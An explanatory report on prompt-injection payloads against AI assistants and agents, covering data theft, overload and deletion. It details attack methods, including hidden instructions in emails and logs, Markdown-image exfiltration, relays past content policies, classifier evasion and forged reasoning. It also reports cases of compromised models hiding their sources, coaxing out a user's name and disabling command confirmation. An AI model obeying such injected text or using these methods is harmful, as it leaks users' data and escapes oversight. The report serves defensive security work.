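# Payloads in attacks on AI systems: how injected instructions cause data theft, overload and file deletion

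## What is a payload when the target is an AI system?

In computer security, a payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, as opposed to the parts that get the attack into a system and set it running. In a virus, it might be the code that encrypts the victim's files. When the target is a system built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, the payload can be an ordinary sentence, such as a request hidden in a web page or an email to forward a document, repeat a task without end or delete a folder. The sentence does harm only if the model follows it and the surrounding software acts on the model's output. Most of the terms for these attacks come from older kinds of attack and describe those more accurately.

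### The older meanings of the word

Computing borrowed "payload" from transport, where it means the part of a load that pays for the journey. In a network, the payload is the message inside a packet, and the headers around it serve only to deliver it. In security, the word then came to mean the part of a virus or worm that carries out the malicious action, while the rest of the program spreads or hides it. The CyberWire's glossary entry, *payload*, includes both the network and the security sense. NIST's *payload*, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers network layers, encryption and satellites, but not attacks.

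The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 is a good example of an attack with distinct parts. The US government's alert, CISA's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), describes three files. One was a dropper, a program that installs another. It scanned the local network for machines that answered on the port Windows uses for file sharing, and spread to them with EternalBlue, code that exploits a flaw in the file-sharing protocol. It also installed a second program that it carried inside itself. That program, with its encrypted plug-ins, locked the victim's files, and a demand for about $300 in bitcoin followed.

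The vector is the route in, here a network connection to an exposed file-sharing port. CISA also listed phishing as a possible route, but later evidence favoured the exposed ports. EternalBlue is the exploit, the technique that turns a flaw into control of the machine. The payload is the encryption of the files.

The exploit and the payload can also work separately in practice. When the security firm Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry on Windows XP, the exploit mostly failed to load the payload or crashed the machine, yet the ransomware worked when the testers started it by hand. A month after the outbreak, a new variant of the Petya ransomware spread through the same exploit with a different payload. Microsoft's March 2017 patch fixed the flaw that the exploit, EternalBlue, needed, whereas a good backup limits the damage from the encryption however the ransomware arrived.

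### How text becomes an instruction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a likely next token, then another, until it has written a reply. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Any information it uses about the current task must be in that window, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has fetched.

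By itself, such a model outputs only text. Developers let it act through tool calls, which are structured requests for ordinary software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. An agent makes tool calls in a loop. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance, by calling a function with inputs the model selected), and feeds the result into the next prompt.

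Suppose a user asks an agent whether any supplier has changed a delivery date. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and the software runs the search and pastes the matching emails into the context window. The model processes them, perhaps requests and processes an attachment, and writes an answer. Once the emails arrive, the context window contains both the user's question and text written by strangers, and the model's next output may be another tool call.

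In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this arrangement by placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022 by analogy with an older database attack. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed instructions into a chatbot to override those of its developer. This is called direct prompt injection, and any user can attempt it.

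*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the system but writes instructions into something it will fetch while serving an innocent user. That user, or the user's employer, is usually the victim. In the passive methods the paper lists, the attacker publishes a web page or a code package and waits for a search engine or a coding assistant to retrieve it. One poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it. A more active method is to email the instructions to a mailbox that a model processes. Users can also deliver the instructions themselves by copying a snippet from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which keeps most of the text out of sight.

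These attacks depend on the model receiving instructions and data together, as one run of text. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) describes how applications build this text from a prompt template, which contains the developer's fixed instructions and gaps that the software fills with a web page, an email or other material for the task. The model has to infer from wording and context which passages are instructions and which are material to work on.

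*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the problem goes beyond careless formatting because a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job description, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model can follow the hidden text as a command.

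Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data by wrapping outside material in tags and training models to rank the developer's instructions above text in a document that looks like an instruction. These measures make injection harder, and David C recommends some of them, but he describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. Filters on what users type can also be bypassed. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but not when the same kind of prompt came in through a web page.

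### Carrier, override wording and payload

In an attack on an AI system, the payload is the action requested in the injected text. The text usually also contains override wording, which is meant to make the model obey. The carrier is the web page, email, file or tool result that delivers the text to the model.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses a similar division. It sorts attacks planted in web pages by attacker intent (what the attacker wants to happen) and by "payload engineering" (how the attacker builds and places the text). Attacker intent corresponds to what this report calls the payload. Payload engineering is divided into delivery methods and jailbreak methods. Delivery methods concern the carrier, such as invisible type, text positioned off the edge of the screen, or scripts that assemble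 the message after the page has loaded. Jailbreak methods are largely override wording, such as a claim to be an administrator.

A scam page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 has all of these. It advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden text aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The page was the carrier. The override wording was a claim that new system instructions had replaced the old ones and that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement. The payload was a single request to approve the advertisement. The page contained 24 attempts to deliver that request, using different hiding places and encodings, presumably so that one would get through if the others failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

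The two schemes do not quite match in one place. Unit 42 counts invisible characters, look-alike letters and split-up sentences among the jailbreak methods. These tricks disguise the payload from a filter but don't make the model more likely to follow it, so it isn't useful to class them as override wording.

Pasquini and colleagues draw the line between persuasion and request more sharply. They call the override wording an "execution trigger", and a trigger joined to a payload an "armed payload". They also write down what a perfect trigger would do. Let G(x) be the model's output for an input x, Σ the application's prompt with a gap for outside text, α the payload and Υ the trigger wrapped around it. Then for every payload and every prompt

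G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α).

The left side is the output when the armed payload sits inside the application's prompt, and the right side is the output when the payload is the whole input. A perfect trigger makes them equivalent, so the model behaves as if it had received only the attacker's request. Since this has to hold for every α, the trigger is reusable, and an attacker could keep it and swap the payload, as criminals did with EternalBlue.

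The formula is a little too strict to describe real attacks. It excludes cases where an agent finishes the user's task and also quietly carries out the attacker's, an outcome the attacker may prefer because the user sees nothing wrong. The trigger also doesn't have to be ordinary language. Pasquini and colleagues generated their triggers with an optimisation procedure, and many are strings of fragments that no person would write.

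Some attacks need no override wording. Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which gets the attacker's text into the context window, from jailbreaking, which gets a model past limits it would otherwise observe. Injection alone may be enough if the text asks for something the model would do anyway. For example, an email assistant that routinely forwards messages is unlikely to refuse to forward one more. Filters that look for commanding or suspicious phrases may miss such a payload because it can be worded like an ordinary request.

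The meaning of "payload" varies in the literature. Many papers and company reports use it for the whole injected text, including the override wording. Unit 42 does this when it describes 22 techniques that attackers used to construct payloads, although its own taxonomy classifies intent separately. Greshake and colleagues write of an email "with a malicious payload" where they mean the entire message to the model. "Payload splitting", a common term, means cutting up text to get it past a filter, whatever the text asks for. The inconsistency matters most when payloads are counted. The scam page above contains 24 payloads if the word means injected texts but one if it means requested actions, so a count of "payloads found" can reflect how attackers hide things much more than what they want.

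A less obvious difference from the older usage is that the target supplies the ability to do harm. WannaCry carried its own encryption code, whereas a sentence asking a model to delete a folder works only if the system under attack has the means to delete it. The system can also supply much of the plan. In one test, Greshake and colleagues used an injected prompt to tell Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify a method. The tester played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot went on to ask about plans for tomorrow, then about work, then whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. After learning the name, it pressed the user to follow a link.

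### Sorting payloads by effect

Security engineers have long sorted harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) gives the definitions used in US government. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper "modification or destruction" of information. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to, or use of, information or a system.

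Data theft is a loss of confidentiality, and moving the data out is called exfiltration. Overload, where an injected instruction uses up computing time, memory or money until a service slows or stops, is a loss of availability. File deletion is a loss of integrity, because NIST lists destruction under that heading, and a loss of availability, because the owner also loses access to the files. WannaCry's encryption falls under both headings too.

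With AI systems, "integrity" has acquired a second meaning. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts the effects of indirect prompt injection into availability, integrity and privacy violations, and defines an integrity violation as one that makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. This definition concerns the model's behaviour rather than the state of anyone's files. Nearly every successful injection violates integrity in this sense, including one that only steals data, and NIST describes some attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy violations. The older definition is more useful for sorting payloads because it is based on what happened to the information.

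The three headings are coarse. Greshake and colleagues wrote the first finer list for indirect prompt injection in 2023, adapting existing catalogues of cyber threats into six categories: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. They then demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 model and could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser. The researchers hid their prompts in the code of pages on their own machines, so they could test a live product without planting anything on the public web. They also ran demonstrations on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, and on small applications they had built themselves, in which the model could search, open a page, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes.

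The attack involving the journalist's name was an example of information gathering. In an example of fraud, an injected prompt made Bing Chat tell the user they could claim a free gift card by verifying an account. The chatbot added the time pressure typical of such scams without being prompted to.

Intrusion covers attacks that give the attacker lasting control of the model. In one demonstration, the compromised model fetched new instructions from a server standing in for the attacker's. In another, it saved part of the injection to its notes. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, which made the model read the injection again. The paper's malware category includes links to harmful downloads and prompts that are themselves a kind of worm. A model that handles email receives such a prompt, looks up the address book and sends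 the text on to every contact.

Payloads that manipulate content make the model do its main job wrongly. Bing Chat followed instructions to give false summaries of search results, and in other tests it slanted its answers on political topics to suit a persona. The availability category covers instructions that make a model useless, block one of its functions, corrupt its search queries or keep it busy with slow background work.

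The paper shows that each kind of effect could happen on the systems of early 2023, mostly with one or a few worked examples, but it gives no success rates. Its custom-built applications returned prepared content and could not affect real systems. The Copilot result was the weakest, since the injection depended heavily on context and was much less effective in larger programs. The paper's lasting contribution is its list of effects, which NIST drew on heavily two years later.

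Of the paper's six categories, fraud and manipulated content are effects on a person, whereas intrusion and much of what the paper calls malware are ways for an attack to persist or spread, and could lead to any effect. The list omits file destruction. None of the tools in the home-made applications could delete a file or run a system command, and the products available at the time could do little more. Payloads changed as tools gained new abilities, and by March 2026 Unit 42 was listing data destruction in its most severe class, alongside denial of service and leaks of sensitive information.

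### How far the comparison with older injection attacks holds

Willison's name for the attack suggests a comparison with SQL injection, and people who design defences still argue about that comparison. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the entire database. Operating system command injection exploits the same mistake in a command line instead of a database query. A program pastes a visitor's text into a command, and the shell, the program that runs such commands, executes the visitor's text along with the rest.

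Brodt and colleagues compare these attacks with prompt injection on ten points. Three matter most for payloads.

| | SQL injection | OS command injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What executes the injected text | Database engine | Operating system shell | Language model |
| Same input, same result? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Typical reach | The database | The operating system | Whatever the application may use or change |

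The most important practical difference is what executes the payload, because that determines whether a clean fix exists. A database engine parses SQL by fixed rules, so a programmer can send it the structure of a query first and the visitor's text separately. With these parameterised queries, the engine never interprets the text as SQL. A language model has no such parser and no separate channel for the text. NIST likens the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, which seems right as an account of the cause. David C objects to engineers inferring from this likeness that a comparable fix must be coming, and argues there is a good chance that none ever will.

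An SQL injection that works on a given database in a given state will work again, but text injected into a language model's input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because the model normally picks its words with some randomness. Greshake and colleagues turned the randomness off to make their demonstrations repeatable, but the result still depends on everything else in the context window, most of which the attacker cannot see. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker asked. One failed attempt is poor evidence of safety when the attacker can publish the same text on a thousand pages.

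Brodt and colleagues argue that the SQL analogy understates the reach of prompt injection, which is part of their case for treating it as a way of delivering malware in stages. The contrast in their table is somewhat too sharp. As David C notes, SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code as the database server, outside the database itself. And prompt injection reaches the operating system only where a developer has given the model a tool that runs commands. Their general point still holds, because the reach of an SQL injection depends mainly on the database and its server, while that of a prompt injection depends on whatever the developer has connected to the model.

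David C suggests a different comparison, to a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf. The mail assistant is allowed to send mail, and the attacker, who isn't, gets the assistant to send it for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so a designer should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

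## What decides how much harm an injected instruction can do?

How much harm an injected instruction can do depends mostly on the program's permissions. The same instruction can be harmless in a program that only writes summaries but delete a company's records in one that can run commands. The wording also matters, because it affects whether the model follows the instruction at all.

### The confused deputy

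Engineers met the underlying problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the operators let it write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

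Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and that its request to open the file didn't show which one applied. As a remedy, Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. To send the notes to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

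An email assistant is in much the same position when a stranger's message directs how it uses the authority its owner gave it. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) draw the same comparison in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Hardy's remedy only partly applies. A developer can hand out tools as capabilities, but the owner's request and the stranger's message both become tokens in one context window, and the resulting tool call doesn't record which of them prompted it. David C passes on the rule of thumb that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

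### What each payload needs

Every payload works only if a model reads the attacker's text and follows it. Theft also requires access to private data and an outbound channel, which is any way for the system's actions to carry information to an outsider. Overload requires only processing time, which every working system has. Deletion requires permission to write or delete files. Write permission is enough because overwriting a file destroys its contents, as Tymshare found. The attacker doesn't have to read the file or receive anything back.

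An email might contain hidden instructions to send the owner's recent messages to an outside address, repeat a search endlessly, and delete every accessible file. How much harm these instructions can do depends on the system that reads the email.

| System reading the email | Theft | Overload | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | At most the text in its context window, if the display offers a way out | One overlong reply | None |
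| Assistant with mailbox access | Messages and attachments, sent by email | Repeated searches and drafts | Mail, if its tools can delete |
| Coding agent with a shell | Any file or password its account can read | Programs that never finish or that fill the disk | Any file its account can change |

The summariser can still mislead its reader, for example by leaving out a warning. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, counts misinformation in a reply among the lower-consequence outcomes. That is usually fair, but the harm depends on what people do with the reply. In David C's example, a recruiter's CV scorer can put the wrong candidate through to interview without using any tools.

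Meta describes a hypothetical email assistant, Email-Bot, that receives a spam email telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The attack works if the bot reads mail from anyone, can see the private inbox and can send new messages freely. The same email fails if the bot processes mail only from trusted senders, has no private data to collect, or can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

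Developers can unintentionally grant the dangerous combination. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a software security organisation's list of common risks, describes a developer who connects an assistant to a mailbox to summarise incoming mail, using an extension that can also send messages. The assistant only needs to read mail, but a malicious email can now make it forward the owner's messages to the attacker.

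A coding agent might read the same email because a developer has asked it to fix a fault that a customer reported. If the agent has a shell, a successful injection can run any program with the agent's privileges. Those privileges may also grow during the attack. Kashyap and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The agent followed instructions in a file or bug report to edit a settings file, which turned off the step where the user confirms each command. It could then run any command without confirmation, and it ran one the attacker had chosen.

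The impact of an injection probably grows unevenly as an agent gains access, rather than in proportion to that access, as Kashyap and colleagues write. An assistant that can read a private mailbox but has no outbound channel cannot leak the mail, but adding one small channel can expose the whole mailbox at once. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly argues that harm to these systems comes from combinations of authorised actions. For example, searching a mailbox and sending a message are both ordinary actions that can be combined to steal the mailbox's contents.

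### The lethal trifecta

The best-known account of these combinations is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, who named prompt injection. It lists three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

Many products have had all three parts of the trifecta. An email tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to the address. Loading an image from the web, or showing a link for the user to click, may be enough to send data out. Willison named 14 products affected between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, in which case no single supplier can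 fix it.

Vendors promptly fixed almost all of those 14 cases, usually by closing the outbound channel. That stops the theft, but the model still reads the attacker's text and may still follow it. Payloads that delete files or keep the system busy work as well as before, because they don't need to send anything out. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests, acknowledges that injected text could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026). Removing an agent's access to private data doesn't prevent deletion or overload either. An agent that maintains a public website may have no access to secrets, but an injection could still make it wipe the site or run up a large bill.

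Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) acknowledges the gap in a November post about Meta's rule. Meta advises that, until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Willison welcomed the addition of "change state", which covers deletion.

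Willison then objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

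Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule cover deletion, but it also makes two of the properties overlap. Permission to write to a company's live database counts both as access to a sensitive system and as the ability to change state. For deletion, the test is therefore whether the agent reads untrusted text and can write to anything valuable. Overload still falls outside the rule unless computing time also counts as a sensitive system. Some system designs do ration computing time. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an operating system that gives each agent a fixed amount of processor time, so an agent that floods a tool with calls uses up only its own share.

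### Multiplying the chances

Permissions set the worst an injection can do. How often it does any harm depends on a chain of events, each with its own probability:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(followed | read) × P(permitted | followed) × P(not stopped | permitted)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each term also assumes the earlier steps have happened. The system must read the text, the model must follow it, the system must have permission for the requested action, and people and safeguards must fail to stop the action in time.

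Take some purely illustrative numbers. AI systems read a hidden instruction 100,000 times, which takes care of the first factor. The model follows it in 1% of those readings. In 10% of those cases the system has the permission the payload needs, and something stops half of the resulting actions:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 harmful actions

If every system had the needed permission, the total would be 500. If none did, it would be zero, however persuasive the text.

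That is one harmful action per 2,000 readings, which is hard to detect by testing. In an August 2026 test that Willison describes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in its coding agent. That is a strong result, but at the illustrative rate, a test of that size would still produce no harmful action about 70% of the time if attempts were independent (0.9995 to the power of 720). A popular web page has far more than 720 readers, so even a rate that low could lead to harmful actions.

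The probabilities have to be conditional because the factors are linked. Developers may give the widest permissions to the newest models, which may also follow the fewest injections, so multiplying averages across all systems could give a badly wrong answer. The 50% for actions stopped may be too high if the safeguard is a person clicking "approve". In an Anthropic study that Willison cites, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. The formula also ignores severity, so it counts forwarding a newsletter the same as wiping a server.

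Alhindi traced one poisoned email through a team of agents that handled a firm's invoices. One agent read supplier email and passed material to a second, which passed it to a coordinator that could edit the bank's list of payees. The email came from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice, and a note in it told any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs (58%), and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those 23 (30%). The attack therefore succeeded in 7 of 40 runs overall, or about 18%.

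The attacker received no money in any run, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the false account stayed on the list, so the next payment to that supplier would have gone to it. A test that counted only payments would have recorded no harm.

A second experiment varied only the agent's permissions. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases, three times each, from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks. The model, the prompt and the list of functions shown to the model stayed the same. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent was allowed to use every function, and 7% of the time when it was allowed to use only those the user's task required.

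Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that carried out every injected instruction, in effect setting the "followed" factor to 100%. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases with full permissions and in 67 (about 27%) with restricted ones. All 67 used functions that the user's own task needed. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs permission to send money, and that permission doesn't limit who receives it.

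The 7% is close to a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's reference solution. A developer who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more. The 48% is a poor guide to current systems, because the only model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is old and small. Comparing the two settings is more informative than either figure alone.

### Why models follow text they only fetched

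Whether a model follows an injected instruction depends heavily on how the text reads. Developers use tags to give each part of a model's input a role, such as system, user or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models internally keep to these roles and concluded that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

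Their instrument was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes for each token and estimates the token's role. Real conversations would have made poor training data, because text marked as the user's also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues instead took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markings for five roles. With the content held constant, the probe could learn only the effect of the markings. They defined a token's "Userness" as

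Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t and the right-hand side is the probability the probe assigns to the user role.

The researchers then marked users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, although it should have fallen to almost zero if the markings determined which role the models assigned to the text. The estimated probability of the tool role never rose above 20%. A model therefore represents an instruction in a fetched web page much like a real user's request if it sounds like one.

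To find out whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed request to send out a file, varying the formatting and the named source. They placed the templates in randomly chosen web pages, asked an agent to summarise each page, and measured the Userness of the request alone. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among templates that named the same source, the attack also succeeded more often when Userness was higher.

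Injected instructions also succeeded more often when they imitated the model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to an injected request, agents sent out the file in 56–70% of trials. Without it, the request succeeded in 0–2% of trials with most models. In a related test on chatbots, success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the forgeries to remove their characteristic style but keep the argument. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

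The rephrasing result is the best evidence that style helps attacks succeed, although rewriting a text can change more than its style. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Ye and colleagues also argue that whatever resistance models show comes from memorised attack patterns. The probes don't test this directly, and they infer it partly from other studies in which persistent attackers defeated models that had scored almost perfectly on standard tests.

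If changing the wording of a request can raise its success rate from 2% to 70%, the 1% in the calculation above can only be an average over the wordings attackers use. Attackers can try many wordings and keep the ones that work. Even if they learn nothing between attempts, 100 attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which is why Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in security.

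## How does an injected instruction steal data?

To steal data, an injected instruction must get the model to find the data, put it in a form that can be sent, and trigger an action that sends it to the attacker. An assistant that answers questions about someone's documents already does the first two steps routinely, so attackers and defenders focus mostly on the third.

### Finding the data and packing it

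The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's files contain. The injected text can describe what to look for, such as an employee's home address, or leave the choice to the model. In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft's assistant for office work), the attacker asked for the most sensitive information in the context window. If the window holds nothing of interest, an agent with a search tool can fetch more data.

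The data then has to be in a form the channel can carry. An email can carry it unchanged, but many attacks use a web address instead. When a program requests an address, the server receives the text that follows the server's name, which is how a search engine learns what someone is searching for. An attacker who runs a server can have the model write the stolen data into that part of the address. When any program requests the address, the server receives the data and can log it, even if it returns only an error. Opening a page therefore sends information to whoever runs the server, though developers tend to think of it as reading.

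Web addresses can't contain spaces or certain other characters, so attackers often have the model encode the data first. A common choice is Base64, which rewrites any data using 64 ordinary characters. Anyone can decode it without a key, but a filter that looks for a name or password in plain text won't find it in the encoded version.

### How little has to get out

Suppose a web address can carry about 1,500 bytes of data. The real limit depends on the browser, the server and whatever sits between them, but that is a reasonable working figure. An API key, the string of characters a program uses to identify itself to an online service, is usually well under 200 bytes, so one request can carry several. A megabyte needs far more:

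1,048,576 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 699 requests

With Base64 it needs about 930, because only 1,125 of the 1,500 bytes are then original data.

The model also has to write all of this out. At roughly four characters to a token, a megabyte of text is about 260,000 tokens, which a model producing 100 tokens a second would take about 44 minutes to write. Stealing an archive this way is slow and conspicuous. A monitor that cut the agent off after 100 requests would stop about six-sevenths of the megabyte from leaving. It would not protect the API key, which was sent in the first request. Whoever holds the key may be able to log in and copy the archive directly.

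An attacker can steal small secrets even without being able to write anything into the address. If a system may open any of N fixed pages, and the attacker can see which one it opened, each request conveys up to log₂N bits of information. With 1,000 pages, that is almost 10 bits. Two requests then have a million possible combinations, enough to identify a six-digit login code. A random 40-character key made of letters and digits contains about 238 bits and would take 24 requests. The method fails if all the permitted pages are on servers whose traffic the attacker can't observe.

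### Images, links and trusted relays

Chat interfaces usually display a model's output as a formatted page. If the output includes the address of an image, the browser fetches the image automatically, which sends any data in the address to the image's server. A link can carry data in the same way, but the data is sent only if the user clicks the link.

The EchoLeak attack used an image to steal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security company's research team, built it. An outsider sends an employee of the target company an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and puts them in the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.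 If the retrieved passages include the outsider's email, the model reads the instructions.

The attacker therefore wants the email to match as many questions as possible. Retrieval systems commonly turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pick the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

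similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q is the vector for the question and p the vector for the passage. A short email has only one vector, so it matches few questions. Aim Labs sent a long one, expecting the system to cut it into chunks, and put each copy of the instructions under a heading about a different office topic, such as leave of absence. Ravia didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked and gives no success rate, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

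Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected prompts, but Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also deleted outside links and images from its replies, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting, and Aim Labs used another.

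The next obstacle was the Content-Security-Policy, a website's list of the places from which the browser may load content. Aim Labs' server wasn't on Microsoft's list for images, so the browser refused to contact it. The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams then fetched an address on the outside server that contained the stolen data.

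Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee. The email included an instruction never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

Ravia calls this form of the confused deputy problem an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside directs the model to private data. The name is meant to help defenders build a specific protection, as programmers did once they had a name for one kind of memory error. A detector could look for emails from outsiders that refer to information they don't contain, but many legitimate emails do this too. A supplier who asks the reader to check last month's contract, for example, is also directing attention to private data. The detector would therefore also have to track where the data goes.

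Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI application. Willison calls it an extended variant of a method already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair, because EchoLeak wrote private data into a Markdown address, which was an old method by 2025, but got the data past this many safeguards without a click, which was new.

The relay problem recurred in June 2026, when researchers disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which exposed emails, company files and login codes. The data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026). Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack, unlike EchoLeak,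 needed one click from the victim.

GrafanaGhost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in April 2026, also used an image but needed no relay. Grafana is software that companies use to monitor their systems, and it often holds financial figures and customer records as well as technical data. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes how an outsider uses a specially written web address to plant instructions in the logs that Grafana's AI assistant reads. Logs are convenient for this because anyone who can send a request to a public website can usually get some text into them.

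Grafana blocked images from outside domains, but the function that checked addresses mistook a certain form of outside address for a path inside Grafana, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026). The browser correctly treated it as another server. The model refused the researchers' first attempts. SecurityWeek reports that they then found a single keyword that led it to treat the instruction as legitimate.

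### Requests the agent makes itself

An agent with a browsing tool can open the attacker's URL directly, so the attack doesn't depend on what the user's screen displays. Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrated this in 2025 on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The user had connected it to a Gmail account and asked it to research the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained instructions, which the sender could hide in tiny or white type. The agent took the employee's name and address from a genuine email and sent them to Radware's server as part of a URL.

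Radware's plain request to send personal data to an outside address failed, as did a version that claimed the user had asked for it. Persuading the agent that the task was legitimate was fairly easy, but getting it to open the address was harder because it flagged the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead. The researchers asked the agent about its tools and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. Once their email named the right tool and told the agent to keep trying, some requests went through, though often without the data.

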